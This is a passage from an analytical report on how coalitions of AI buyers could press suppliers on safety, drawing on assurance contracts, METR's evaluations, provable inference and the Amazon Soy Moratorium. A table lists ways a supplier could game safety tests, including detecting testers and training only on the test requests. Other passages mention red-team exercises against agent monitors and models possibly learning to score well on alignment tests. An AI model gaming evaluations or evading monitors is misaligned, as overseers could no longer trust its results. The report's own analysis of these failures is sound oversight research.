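It is hard to know how far any of this applies to companies. A typical contribution in the 2021 experiment was worth about 60 US cents, and every project was worth funding. A company deciding whether to risk $500,000 would consult its lawyers and probably talk to some of the other nine companies. Those conversations could help them settle who joins, but could also let holdouts argue that others should join instead.

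### Why voluntary coalitions tend to stay small

A coalition can also shrink after it forms. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues study cartels, whose members sell less to raise the price. Outsiders get the higher price without selling less, so they take a disproportionate share of the gain. A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. With a finite number of identical firms, a stable cartel always exists, but it may be small.

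Barrett (1994) used similar reasoning to study environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. When many countries share a resource, such treaties can achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately. Treaties among a few countries have better prospects. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, an example given in FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, succeeded with only four members. *A Theory of International Co-operation*, also by Barrett, finds that a treaty can keep all 200 or so countries cooperating only when the gains from cooperation are small.

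Some arithmetic explains this surprising result. Suppose there is no threshold, and each company that joins a coalition pays 5 and improves safety by an amount worth 2 to every one of the ten companies. Two members would each lose 1, so they would not join. Three members would each gain 1, and none of them would leave, because the other two would then leave too. With four members, each would gain 3, but any of them could leave and gain 6 without paying. The coalition therefore stops at three, and the ten companies gain 45 in total instead of the 150 they would gain if all of them joined.

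If each member's effort were worth only 0.6 to every company, the coalition would need nine members to be worthwhile. Nine would stay, but even if all ten companies joined, they would gain only 10 in total. When the gains are large, the effort is worthwhile for just a few members, so the other companies can free-ride on them.

A condition that a supplier either accepts or refuses avoids some of the free-riding problem, because if eight members are needed to win acceptance, seven achieve nothing. A coalition that funds safety research, where each extra dollar helps a little, is more likely to shrink to a few committed members.

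RE100 and the International Accord each have hundreds of members, so voluntary coalitions can grow well beyond the size these models predict. But many RE100 members save money or improve their reputation by joining, and unions can take brands to arbitration under the Accord. Neither coalition relies only on its members' willingness to pay for a benefit that outsiders share.

### Penalties for outsiders and benefits for members

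Members of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, dropped out one by one as cutting emissions became costly. "There were no penalties for dropping out," the economist William Nordhaus explained in a lecture reported in IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014). In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus finds that without sanctions, only climate coalitions that cut emissions very little are stable. He proposes a club whose members limit their emissions and penalise imports from non-members. Inside Story describes a version with a carbon price of about $25 a tonne and a 4% tariff on non-members. In Nordhaus's model, small trade penalties can hold together a large coalition that cuts emissions much further.

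In the ten-company example, an outsider gets 8 and a member gets 3, so the penalty for staying out would have to exceed 5 to make the last two companies join. Buyers have no penalty comparable to a tariff. They could refuse to do business with companies outside the coalition, but they would lose customers and might break competition law.

Reserving benefits for members is more practical. Tabarrok shows that if only those who pledge can use the good, pledging is best for everyone, however many pledges the contract requires. A coalition of AI buyers cannot keep a safer model to itself, and it would not want to, since part of its purpose is to protect outsiders. But it could offer members advice from shared experts or the evaluator's findings a few weeks early. The supplier might also give members a discount because one examination replaces many separate checks. For a customer that spends $2.2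 million a year, a 5% discount is worth $110,000, only about a fifth of the $500,000 needed here.

### When nobody knows how many members are enough

The example assumes that everyone knows the supplier will give in to eight members, but the supplier has strong reason to conceal that number. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) argues that Tabarrok's result depends on a perfectly sharp threshold, and that any smoother response would bring back underfunding.

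Suppose the number of members needed to make the supplier give in is equally likely to be six, seven, eight, nine or ten. Each member from the sixth to the tenth then raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth 1.6 to a company, but the company would have to pay 5 to join. No company will therefore sign up if the coalition goes ahead regardless of how many others do.

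Organisers can partly solve this by choosing their own threshold. If the pledges lapse unless all ten companies sign, each company again has to choose between gaining 3 and gaining nothing. But the organisers must be willing to let the pledges lapse at nine signatures, even though each of the nine could still expect to gain 1.4 by going ahead. If the tenth company expected the others to go ahead anyway, it would hold out, because it could expect to gain 6.4 without paying anything.

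### Members that compete with one another

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that buy from one AI provider and compete for the same consumers. The provider may spend too little on safety because it cannot collect the full value that safety has for its customers, which gives those customers a reason to pay jointly. But a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise and increases when its rivals' costs rise, especially if their products are similar. The model covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, rather than catastrophes. Still, rivalry should affect a bank in much the same way if it joins a coalition while its main competitor stays out.

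Suppose each of the two free-riders takes business worth 2 from every member, perhaps because they can use a new model that members have to wait for. Each member would then lose 1 instead of gaining 3, and the coalition would collapse. Organisers could set a threshold for each industry, so that a bank's pledge binds only if most of its main competitors also sign. AI companies face a similar problem. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less.

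Suppliers and rivals may also watch who signs first. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) points out that when people risk retaliation for speaking out, opponents can concentrate on whoever goes public first. An AI company could likewise offer the first signatories worse terms, or discounts if they withdraw. Secret pledges would prevent this, but members may need the encouragement of seeing others sign. In the Purdue experiment without a bonus, drives that started slowly usually fell well short. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of pledges but keep the names sealed until the coalition reaches its threshold.

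### Paying the bonus and enforcing the pledge

A foundation could put up the failure payment. In the example, it would owe the most, $700,000, if exactly seven companies pledged. According to Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, bonuses should always work in theory if the most the sponsor could owe is no more than the net value of the good. Here, eight members would together pay $4 million for something worth $8 million to the ten companies, so the net value would be $4 million, well above the $700,000. Subjects in the paper's laboratory experiment followed the theory only roughly.

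The foundation's greater risk is misjudging how much companies value the condition. If it were worth only 4 to each company, seven would pledge and collect the payment, but none would become the eighth and pay 5. Tabarrok works through a case in which valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and finds that a profit-seeking sponsor's offer to a large group succeeds only half the time. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, another LessWrong post, argues that these contracts will rarely raise much money, because it is hard to find many people who each value the good above some minimum.

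One advantage of the sponsor's risk is that a company could take the bonus offer as a sign that the sponsor expects the drive to succeed. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, show that sponsors of strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them.

Members have to keep their pledges after the coalition forms, because an AI company releases new models and each may need its own examination. If pledges last a year, the eight members must decide every year whether to renew, and one might leave just after the supplier has paid for an examination. The coalition could discourage this with a rule that all pledges lapse if membership falls below eight. A merger or bankruptcy could also trigger the rule, so the remaining members should have perhaps six months to find a replacement.

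Crowdfunding sites can collect the money as soon as a drive succeeds, whereas buyers mostly promise how they will behave later. A deposit would make their promises easier to enforce. In an earlier example, a company would lose $400,000 by leaving its supplier and only $100,000 by breaking its pledge, so it would break the pledge and stay. If breaking the pledge also meant forfeiting a deposit of more than $300,000, the company would do better to leave. An escrow agent could hold the deposits and give any forfeited money to the evaluator, so that members could not profit by accusing one another. Someone would also have to check members' invoices, including those for models bought through a cloud company.

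Promises without such checks have a poor record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on commitments from 2023 and gave only five credit for reporting safety evaluations. It recommends clearly defined commitments that the public can verify. Those companies mostly sell AI, but a buyer that wants a new model has similar reasons not to keep a promise. Large deposits would help, but some companies would then refuse to sign, and the coalition might never reach eight companies.

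## What buyers can check about an AI company's safety practices

Deposits can make the members' promises believable, but a coalition also needs to know whether the AI company is keeping its own. Anyone with an ordinary account can check some safety conditions. Checking others requires documents that the company publishes. Conditions on training, security and the use of unreleased models inside the company are the hardest to check, because outsiders see almost none of this unless the company gives them access.

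### Six conditions a contract might contain

The table gives two conditions of each kind. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Kind | Condition | What a buyer needs to check it | How a company could meet it on paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model refuses 99% of a set of requests for help with cyberattacks | An account and the test requests | Train the model to refuse those requests and few others |
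| Behaviour | Hired testers spend 200 hours on the model and cannot get around its safeguards | An account and skilled testers | Recognise the testers' accounts and give them stricter safeguards |
| Documents | The company publishes its safety test results before each release | The published report | Run many tests and publish the flattering ones |
| Documents | The company holds a current certificate for how it manages AI risks | The certificate and its scope | Write procedures that staff ignore when a release is urgent |
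| Internal conduct | Only 50 named people can copy the weights | Access records and an inspection of the systems | Leave the weights open to automated programs that hundreds of staff control |
| Internal conduct | Staff do not use a new model until an evaluator has examined it | Usage logs and private interviews with staff | Call widespread use a "trial" |

Outside evaluators can test a model cheaply. If an evaluator draws 1,000 requests at random from the kind that criminals make, and the model refuses them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of such requests. If criminals made 100,000 of these requests a day, up to about 300 might still succeed. The test also doesn't cover kinds of requests that the evaluator didn't think of.

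Documents can cover more, but a buyer has to trust whoever wrote them. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI developers on openness, gives Anthropic credit for describing where it gets its training data. Anthropic lists public web pages, data from other companies and paid contractors, data from users who opted in, and data it generated itself. A buyer learns these categories but can't confirm that Anthropic used no other data.

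Customers already rely on promises about internal conduct that they cannot check. Many suppliers offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no copy of a customer's requests. As Kang (2026) points out in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, customers get no evidence that the supplier's software enforces this. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported signs of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models for others, some involving requests sent under such a promise. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to these companies, then stopped treating 125 of their services as keeping no data. Businesses wanted this promise for their own protection, but it took a special investigation to find signs that some suppliers might be breaking it.

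### What METR learned inside Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, got an unusually close look at Anthropic's internal conduct to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If models help build their successors, Anthropic and everyone else may have less time to find faults in each one.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a METR team spent 11 weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, computing and the performance of unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

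METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and its reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might have read it differently, and the public cannot check whether that is so.

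The access also had limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Even so, METR learned something no customer could have. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but it would have left most readers thinking the speedup was further below 2 than it was.

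METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in its amended share-listing documents that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

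METR (2026) published harsher findings about Anthropic in May. It judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report cited a staff survey that METR considered very weak evidence. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can therefore still criticise it in public, although outsiders cannot know what it might have written with more freedom.

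In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report at all, and thinks Congress should demand the full version. Customers can't compel a company to release it, but they could negotiate two protections in advance. First, the evaluator would publish a verdict on each condition in the contract (met, not met, or could not tell), and the company could redact the evidence but not the verdict. Second, another evaluator could read the evidence the company redacted, under a duty of confidentiality. If the company's real concern is that rivals would learn its methods, it should have little objection to this.

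### Audits, certificates and disclosure laws

Outside evaluators now see much more than they did a year or two ago. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, so a coalition would want to know how Accenture keeps that work separate from its evaluations.

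METR's *Updates* lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also lists two three-week exercises, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, in which researchers tried to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. The researchers found new weaknesses in both exercises. For a separate report on the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside an AI company, four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) gave METR access to internal models for testing. They also had a say over the use of non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

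All these examinations depend on the company's consent, and most cover a single subject or a few weeks. But for some models they come close to what the ten buyers in the earlier example wanted, so a coalition would now have to ask for more. It could ask for examinations of models that the company uses only internally, or insist that the evaluator decide what to examine.

A certificate is easier for a purchasing department to handle than a 100-page evaluation. The main international one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which Anthropic obtained in January 2025. An auditor checks that the organisation has policies for AI, assigns responsibility for them, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so a company could hold the certificate and sell a model that fails both behavioural tests in the table. Many business customers also ask for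 a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses a supplier's controls over matters such as security and privacy. These reports can help protect a customer's data, but they do not cover whether a model will help someone plan a cyberattack.

Disclosure laws let buyers see more of a company's internal practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The act forbids materially false statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But it doesn't require an outside audit, and companies may redact trade secrets. They send summaries of the risks from using their models internally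 to a state emergency office, not to customers.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Developers give much of the detail to regulators in confidence. A coalition could start by asking suppliers to show its evaluator the unredacted versions of what they have already written under both laws. This would take a supplier very little work, so a refusal would be informative.

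### How companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that each company had done what it promised.

| When companies signed | Number | Average score |
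|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. The first group of companies had a few more weeks to publish evidence than the second, but that hardly explains a gap of 24 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing. If so, the highest-scoring companies may have been those that had to change the least to keep their promises.

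These scores measure what companies disclose rather than what they do. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could keep its promise and still score zero. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies had no public evidence. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but at least one company had published enough to get credit on each of the three questions about weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

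A high score can be just as misleading. Companies averaged 92% for helping people identify AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got full marks because they did not make models that produce either. A coalition could make the same mistake by crediting a supplier with meeting a condition that never applied to it.

Two researchers scored every answer separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, largely because the commitments were vague. One commitment, for instance, was to "empower" trust and safety teams. If a buyer withheld payment over a promise like that, the supplier's lawyers could easily argue that the company had kept it.

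### Proving which model wrote an answer

An evaluator may examine one model while customers receive another. The supplier might switch to a cheaper version, or an attacker might tamper with the answers on their way to the customer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that could expose such a substitution. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works.

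The supplier first computes a commitment, a digital fingerprint that ties the supplier to one set of weights. For each answer, the supplier can then produce a mathematical proof that the model with those weights generated the answer. The customer's computer checks the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights. An evaluator could publish the fingerprint of the model it examined, and customers could check that their answers came from that model.

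The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. Making the fingerprint took about 39 minutes, and one fingerprint covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds. Producing a proof takes around 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load in the tests.

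A customer would need to check only a sample of the answers. If the supplier proved that one answer in 1,000 came from the promised model, its computing costs for that customer would rise by about 7%. A customer that sent 300,000 requests could then check 300 answers. If the supplier had secretly used a different model for 1% of all answers, the customer would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the customer would have to choose which answers to check at random, and only after receiving them. Otherwise, the supplier could use the promised model just for the answers it knew would be checked.

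FlashProve is not ready for this yet. Its developers have proved mathematically that the method is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they won't promise the running code matches the version they proved sound. Someone would have to check that by hand.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development. They could be only part of that verification, because a proof about an answer contains no information about how the model was trained. If a thief copied the weights of a carefully trained model, the thief and the company that trained it could produce equally valid proofs, because the method starts from the weights, regardless of where they came from. A supplier could prove its answers just as easily if it had skipped every safety test or if its staff were using a more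 dangerous model internally.

### A standards body designed by the sellers

Checking safety practices would be easier for buyers if every developer took the same test. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. The body's proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, as The Information reports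 in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

A coalition could then add a single sentence to its contracts requiring that a model pass the body's test, without inventing its own. The requirement would apply to all three leading companies at once. That would suit Anthropic, which seems willing to take the costlier steps only if its rivals do too.

If AI companies write the safety tests themselves, they could leave out the ones their own models fail. Suppose three companies are choosing from ten tests, each company's model fails a different one, and each company can veto one test. All three models would pass the remaining seven. The companies might also exclude their internal use of the models, keep failures confidential, or set requirements that only a very large developer can afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the biggest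 American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, so Gomez is not neutral, but a smaller competitor is also well placed to notice rules that would shut it out.

FINRA offers limited reassurance as a precedent because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and has to approve most of its rules. The AI companies intend to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information. Buyers could provide a little of the missing oversight by refusing to accept the body's certificates until it publishes failed tests and gives outsiders real power over what it tests. Companies hold only a third of the member seats on the Fair Labor Association's board, and a coalition could reasonably ask the AI companies to accept the same limit.

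### What to demand first

A common test would still need something reliable to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra works at METR, which would benefit from more auditing, so the warning deserves some weight. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

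Suppose a contract required the chance of losing control of a model to be below one in 10,000. The supplier could meet this condition with a calculation based on assumptions that even the coalition's experts couldn't check. A coalition should therefore demand access and published evaluator findings before it demands outcomes that nobody can measure.

In the first year, the contract could require the supplier to give an evaluator access, preserve the records the evaluator needs and let it publish its verdicts. The contract could also require the few outcomes that can already be measured, such as fixing a particular fault by a deadline or refusing a set of requests the developer has never seen. The coalition could add a pass mark for a harder question once two teams working separately can examine the same model and reach roughly the same answer.

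This would be slow, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that there may not be much time. A developer could cooperate with every examination for a year while its models became more dangerous. But a pass mark that nobody can measure would not prevent that either, because the developer would decide whether it had passed.

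## When demand moves to buyers outside the coalition

A supplier's replacement rate, the share of lost sales it can replace by selling to others, depends mainly on whether other customers are waiting and how much they would pay.

### How much outsiders offset

When a coalition's members buy less, the price tends to fall. Outsiders then buy more, which causes leakage, and suppliers produce less because each sale earns less.

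Suppose members hold a share s of a whole market and cut their purchases by an amount Δ, measured as a percentage of that market. The price falls by x percent. For each 1% fall in price, outsiders increase their purchases by d percent and suppliers reduce their output by e percent. Outsiders hold 1 − s of the market, so they buy an extra (1 − s)dx, while output falls by ex. These two changes together must equal the members' cut:

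Δ = (1 − s)dx + ex

Leakage, L, is the outsiders' part of that total:

L = (1 − s)d / (e + (1 − s)d)

The table shows the result when d is 1.

| Members' share of the market | e = 1 | e = 0.2 | e = 0 (fixed supply) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 43% | 79% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 71% | 100% |
| 90% | 9% | 33% | 100% |

The formula holds for small cuts. When supply is fixed, even a very large coalition cannot reduce total use, because the price falls until outsiders take everything the members gave up.

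But the supplier may still lose a lot of money. Suppose members with a quarter of the market leave altogether, supply is fixed and outsiders spend the same total amount whatever the price. The price must fall by 25% for outsiders to use all the capacity. Leakage is 100%, yet the supplier's revenue falls by the full 25%, so its replacement rate is zero. If outsiders responded twice as strongly to the price, the supplier would replace nearly half of the lost revenue.

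The coalition is in a much worse position if customers are already waiting to buy at the current price, because the supplier can sell them the members' capacity without a discount and lose almost nothing.

### Whether AI companies have capacity to spare

In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies that used Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures were 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini, according to the technology analyst Patience. Some of these companies would presumably buy capacity that a coalition gave up. The survey overstates how many companies are waiting for capacity, though, because some of those it counts had used up their plan's allowance and chose not to pay for more.

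Anthropic's own purchases also point to a shortage. In October, *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the company was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic buys expensive short-term capacity when demand outruns its long-term supply, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The company spent $5 billion this way in the third quarter, about half of its total computing bill, which *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts at nearly $10 billion.

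The shortage may be easing. At the end of November, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by nearly 30%. Anthropic might need fewer rented chips because demand has slowed or because cheaper capacity has arrived. More capacity is probably coming either way. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) argues that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop growth in compute soon.

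Anthropic also decides how much of its capacity to sell. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most of the rest to research and development. If members left and nobody replaced them, Anthropic would lose their revenue but could use the freed capacity to train its next model. That could work against a coalition that wanted slower development.

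The replacement rate should fall as a coalition grows, because waiting customers will spend only so much. Suppose they would spend another $500 million a quarter with Anthropic. A hundred average large customers together spend about $100 million a quarter, so Anthropic could replace all of their spending and they would have no leverage. If customers providing 25% of its revenue left, Anthropic would lose $4.2 billion in quarterly sales and could replace only 12% of it. At an 85% margin, its quarterly profit would fall by about $3.1 billion even after that replacement.

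A coalition would do best to set its deadline for a time when suppliers have idle capacity. A supplier that has already paid for computing it cannot use saves almost nothing when a customer leaves, so it would lose closer to 100% of the customer's spending than 85%. Anthropic could soon avoid part of that loss by ending computing agreements. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Anthropic has two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and that either side can give 90 days' notice to end one from January 2027 and the other from March.

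### Rivals and open-weight models

Coalition members who leave a developer because it refuses their safety condition will usually move to one that accepts it. If the second developer has no spare capacity, it can only serve them by turning other customers away, and those customers may go to the developer the members left. If they do, the two groups will have swapped suppliers, and neither developer will sell less.

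Customers can also leave a developer that accepts the coalition's conditions. Suppose members supply 10% of its revenue and want it to delay a new model by a month while an evaluator finishes work. If customers who supply an eighth of the remaining revenue would rather switch to a rival than wait, accepting would cost the developer about 11% of its revenue, while refusing would cost at most 10%. The developer would refuse even if the examination were free. This is another reason to make the same demand of all the leading developers at once.

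Impatient customers could still switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A boycott puts little pressure on a developer that gives its model away, and the model can be copied without limit, although users still need chips to run it. Some coalition members might switch too. Switching could make misuse harder to stop, because people who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards and no supplier monitors how they use it.

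A coalition could apply its condition to open-weight models as well. An evaluator can test these models without the developer's permission, though usually only after release. Members could agree not to use one until the evaluator had published its results. This would stop members from using open-weight models to avoid their own pledge, but it would have no effect on anyone else.

### Conditions for members only and conditions for everyone

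A supplier can meet some conditions by changing members' accounts, but others require it to change the model or how it runs the company.

| Condition | Can the supplier limit it to members? | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each payment an AI agent makes | Yes, with an account setting | Members and their own customers |
| The model refuses more requests about cyberattacks | Yes, with a filter on members' accounts | Few people, because criminals would use other accounts |
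| An evaluator examines the model before release | Only by selling members a different model | Anyone the model might harm |
| The developer removes dangerous material from the training data | Only by training a second model | Anyone the model might harm |
| The developer protects the weights against theft | Not if everyone uses the same model | Anyone a thief might harm |

Account settings cost little, and they create little free-riding because customers who don't join the coalition don't get them. But they also do little for people outside the contract. Conditions on training and security protect those people, though every other customer benefits from them without paying.

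Once a supplier has accepted a condition on the model, it matters little to the coalition if demand shifts to that supplier's other customers, because they are buying the same examined model. Such a shift is mainly a problem while the coalition is still threatening to leave.

The supplier might try to avoid this by splitting its products. It could keep selling last year's examined model to members, which would be much less expensive than training a second frontier model just for them, and sell the new, unexamined one to everyone else. To prevent this, members would have to refuse to buy anything from a developer that releases any frontier model without an examination. Members would then be giving up more, so fewer companies might join.

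### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

Grain traders in Brazil have tried a similar agreement on a large scale. In May 2006, Greenpeace linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation in the Amazon. By July, two Brazilian trade associations had promised that their members would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land there. Their members bought about 90% of the region's soy. The promise was meant to last two years, but the traders kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely.

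*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) describes how the traders enforced the moratorium. Each year a working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies compared maps of soy fields with satellite records of deforestation. It then listed the farms that had broken the rule, and traders had to check the list before buying. The cut-off date was July 2006, but the group later moved it to July 2008.

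To estimate the effect, Heilmayr and colleagues compared changes in deforestation on land that suits soy with changes on land that does not, both in the Amazon and in the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region that the moratorium did not cover. They concluded that the moratorium reduced deforestation in the parts of the Amazon suitable for soy by 35% over its first decade, saving 18,000 square kilometres of forest, give or take 9,000. They found no clear reduction where the working group did not monitor farms and the farms were not on the public property register. The traders' promise apparently had little effect unless somebody could connect cleared land to a particular farm.

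Moffette and Gibbs, in *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, found that the moratorium pushed some soy growing into the neighboring, less regulated Cerrado, but onto land that farmers had already cleared, mainly pasture. Heilmayr and colleagues found no evidence that the moratorium significantly increased deforestation in the Cerrado, although they could not rule out effects farther away.

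Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, reached a less favourable estimate with an economic model. They calculated that the moratorium prevented 409,000 hectares of deforestation between 2011 and 2016 where it applied, but that 53% of this leaked to other places in Brazil, mostly elsewhere in the Amazon rather than the Cerrado. The net reduction across Brazil was 194,000 hectares. Only about 3% leaked abroad, mainly because American farmers could grow more soy on existing farmland.

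The two studies disagree about the parts of the Amazon that the working group did not monitor. Heilmayr and colleagues found no relative increase in deforestation there, but they used the Cerrado for comparison, so they would have missed leakage that affected both places equally. Villoria and colleagues did not observe leakage directly, and their main estimate assumed that the moratorium worked only in places where its members bought at least 75% of the exported soy. Those places covered just 10% of Brazil's forests. The true leakage rate could be well below 53%, but even at 53% the moratorium saved a lot of forest.

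Traders also bought some soy through middlemen. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* reports that only 45% of traders wrote the moratorium's terms into their contracts for indirect purchases. AI buyers have a similar gap, because a member that never buys an unexamined model directly may still use one inside its accounting or customer-service software. Its pledge would have to cover the software it buys as well.

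### How the soy agreement collapsed

In August 2025 CADE, Brazil's competition authority, opened a case against the two trade associations and 30 exporters after a complaint from a congressional agriculture committee. CADE suspected that competing buyers had illegally agreed on terms for buying soy. It ordered the working group to stop its audits and stop sharing its lists, and companies faced fines of up to 20% of a year's turnover. A week later a federal judge overturned the order as "disproportionate and premature", according to AFP's *Brazil court restores Amazon-protecting soy moratorium* (2025).

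At the end of September CADE upheld the order but suspended it until 2026. One of its commissioners argued that exchanging information about suppliers and sales volumes could harm competition even if the companies never discussed prices. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the moratorium, which is some evidence against price-fixing. The researchers were not neutral, because Reis works for WWF-Brazil, which belonged to the working group.

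A tax law seems to have damaged the moratorium more than the competition case did. Mato Grosso, the state that grows the most soy, removed tax breaks from companies whose environmental standards were stricter than the law required. In January 2026 Abiove, the association representing most of the largest traders, withdrew from the moratorium. By July its website no longer listed any companies as signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

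On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered CADE to shelve its cases (Richter, *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja*, 2026), which CADE did (MLex, *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). But the court also allowed states to withhold the tax breaks. By then none of the traders still belonged to the moratorium, and Abiove referred to it in the past tense when welcoming the ruling (Sá Pessoa, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws*, 2026). Rausch and colleagues expect its end to cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, although the true figure could be 50% lower or higher.

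An AI coalition could be vulnerable in the same way. A government that wanted to protect its AI companies could weaken the coalition without banning it, by refusing tax breaks or public contracts to companies that joined.

### What has kept leakage down

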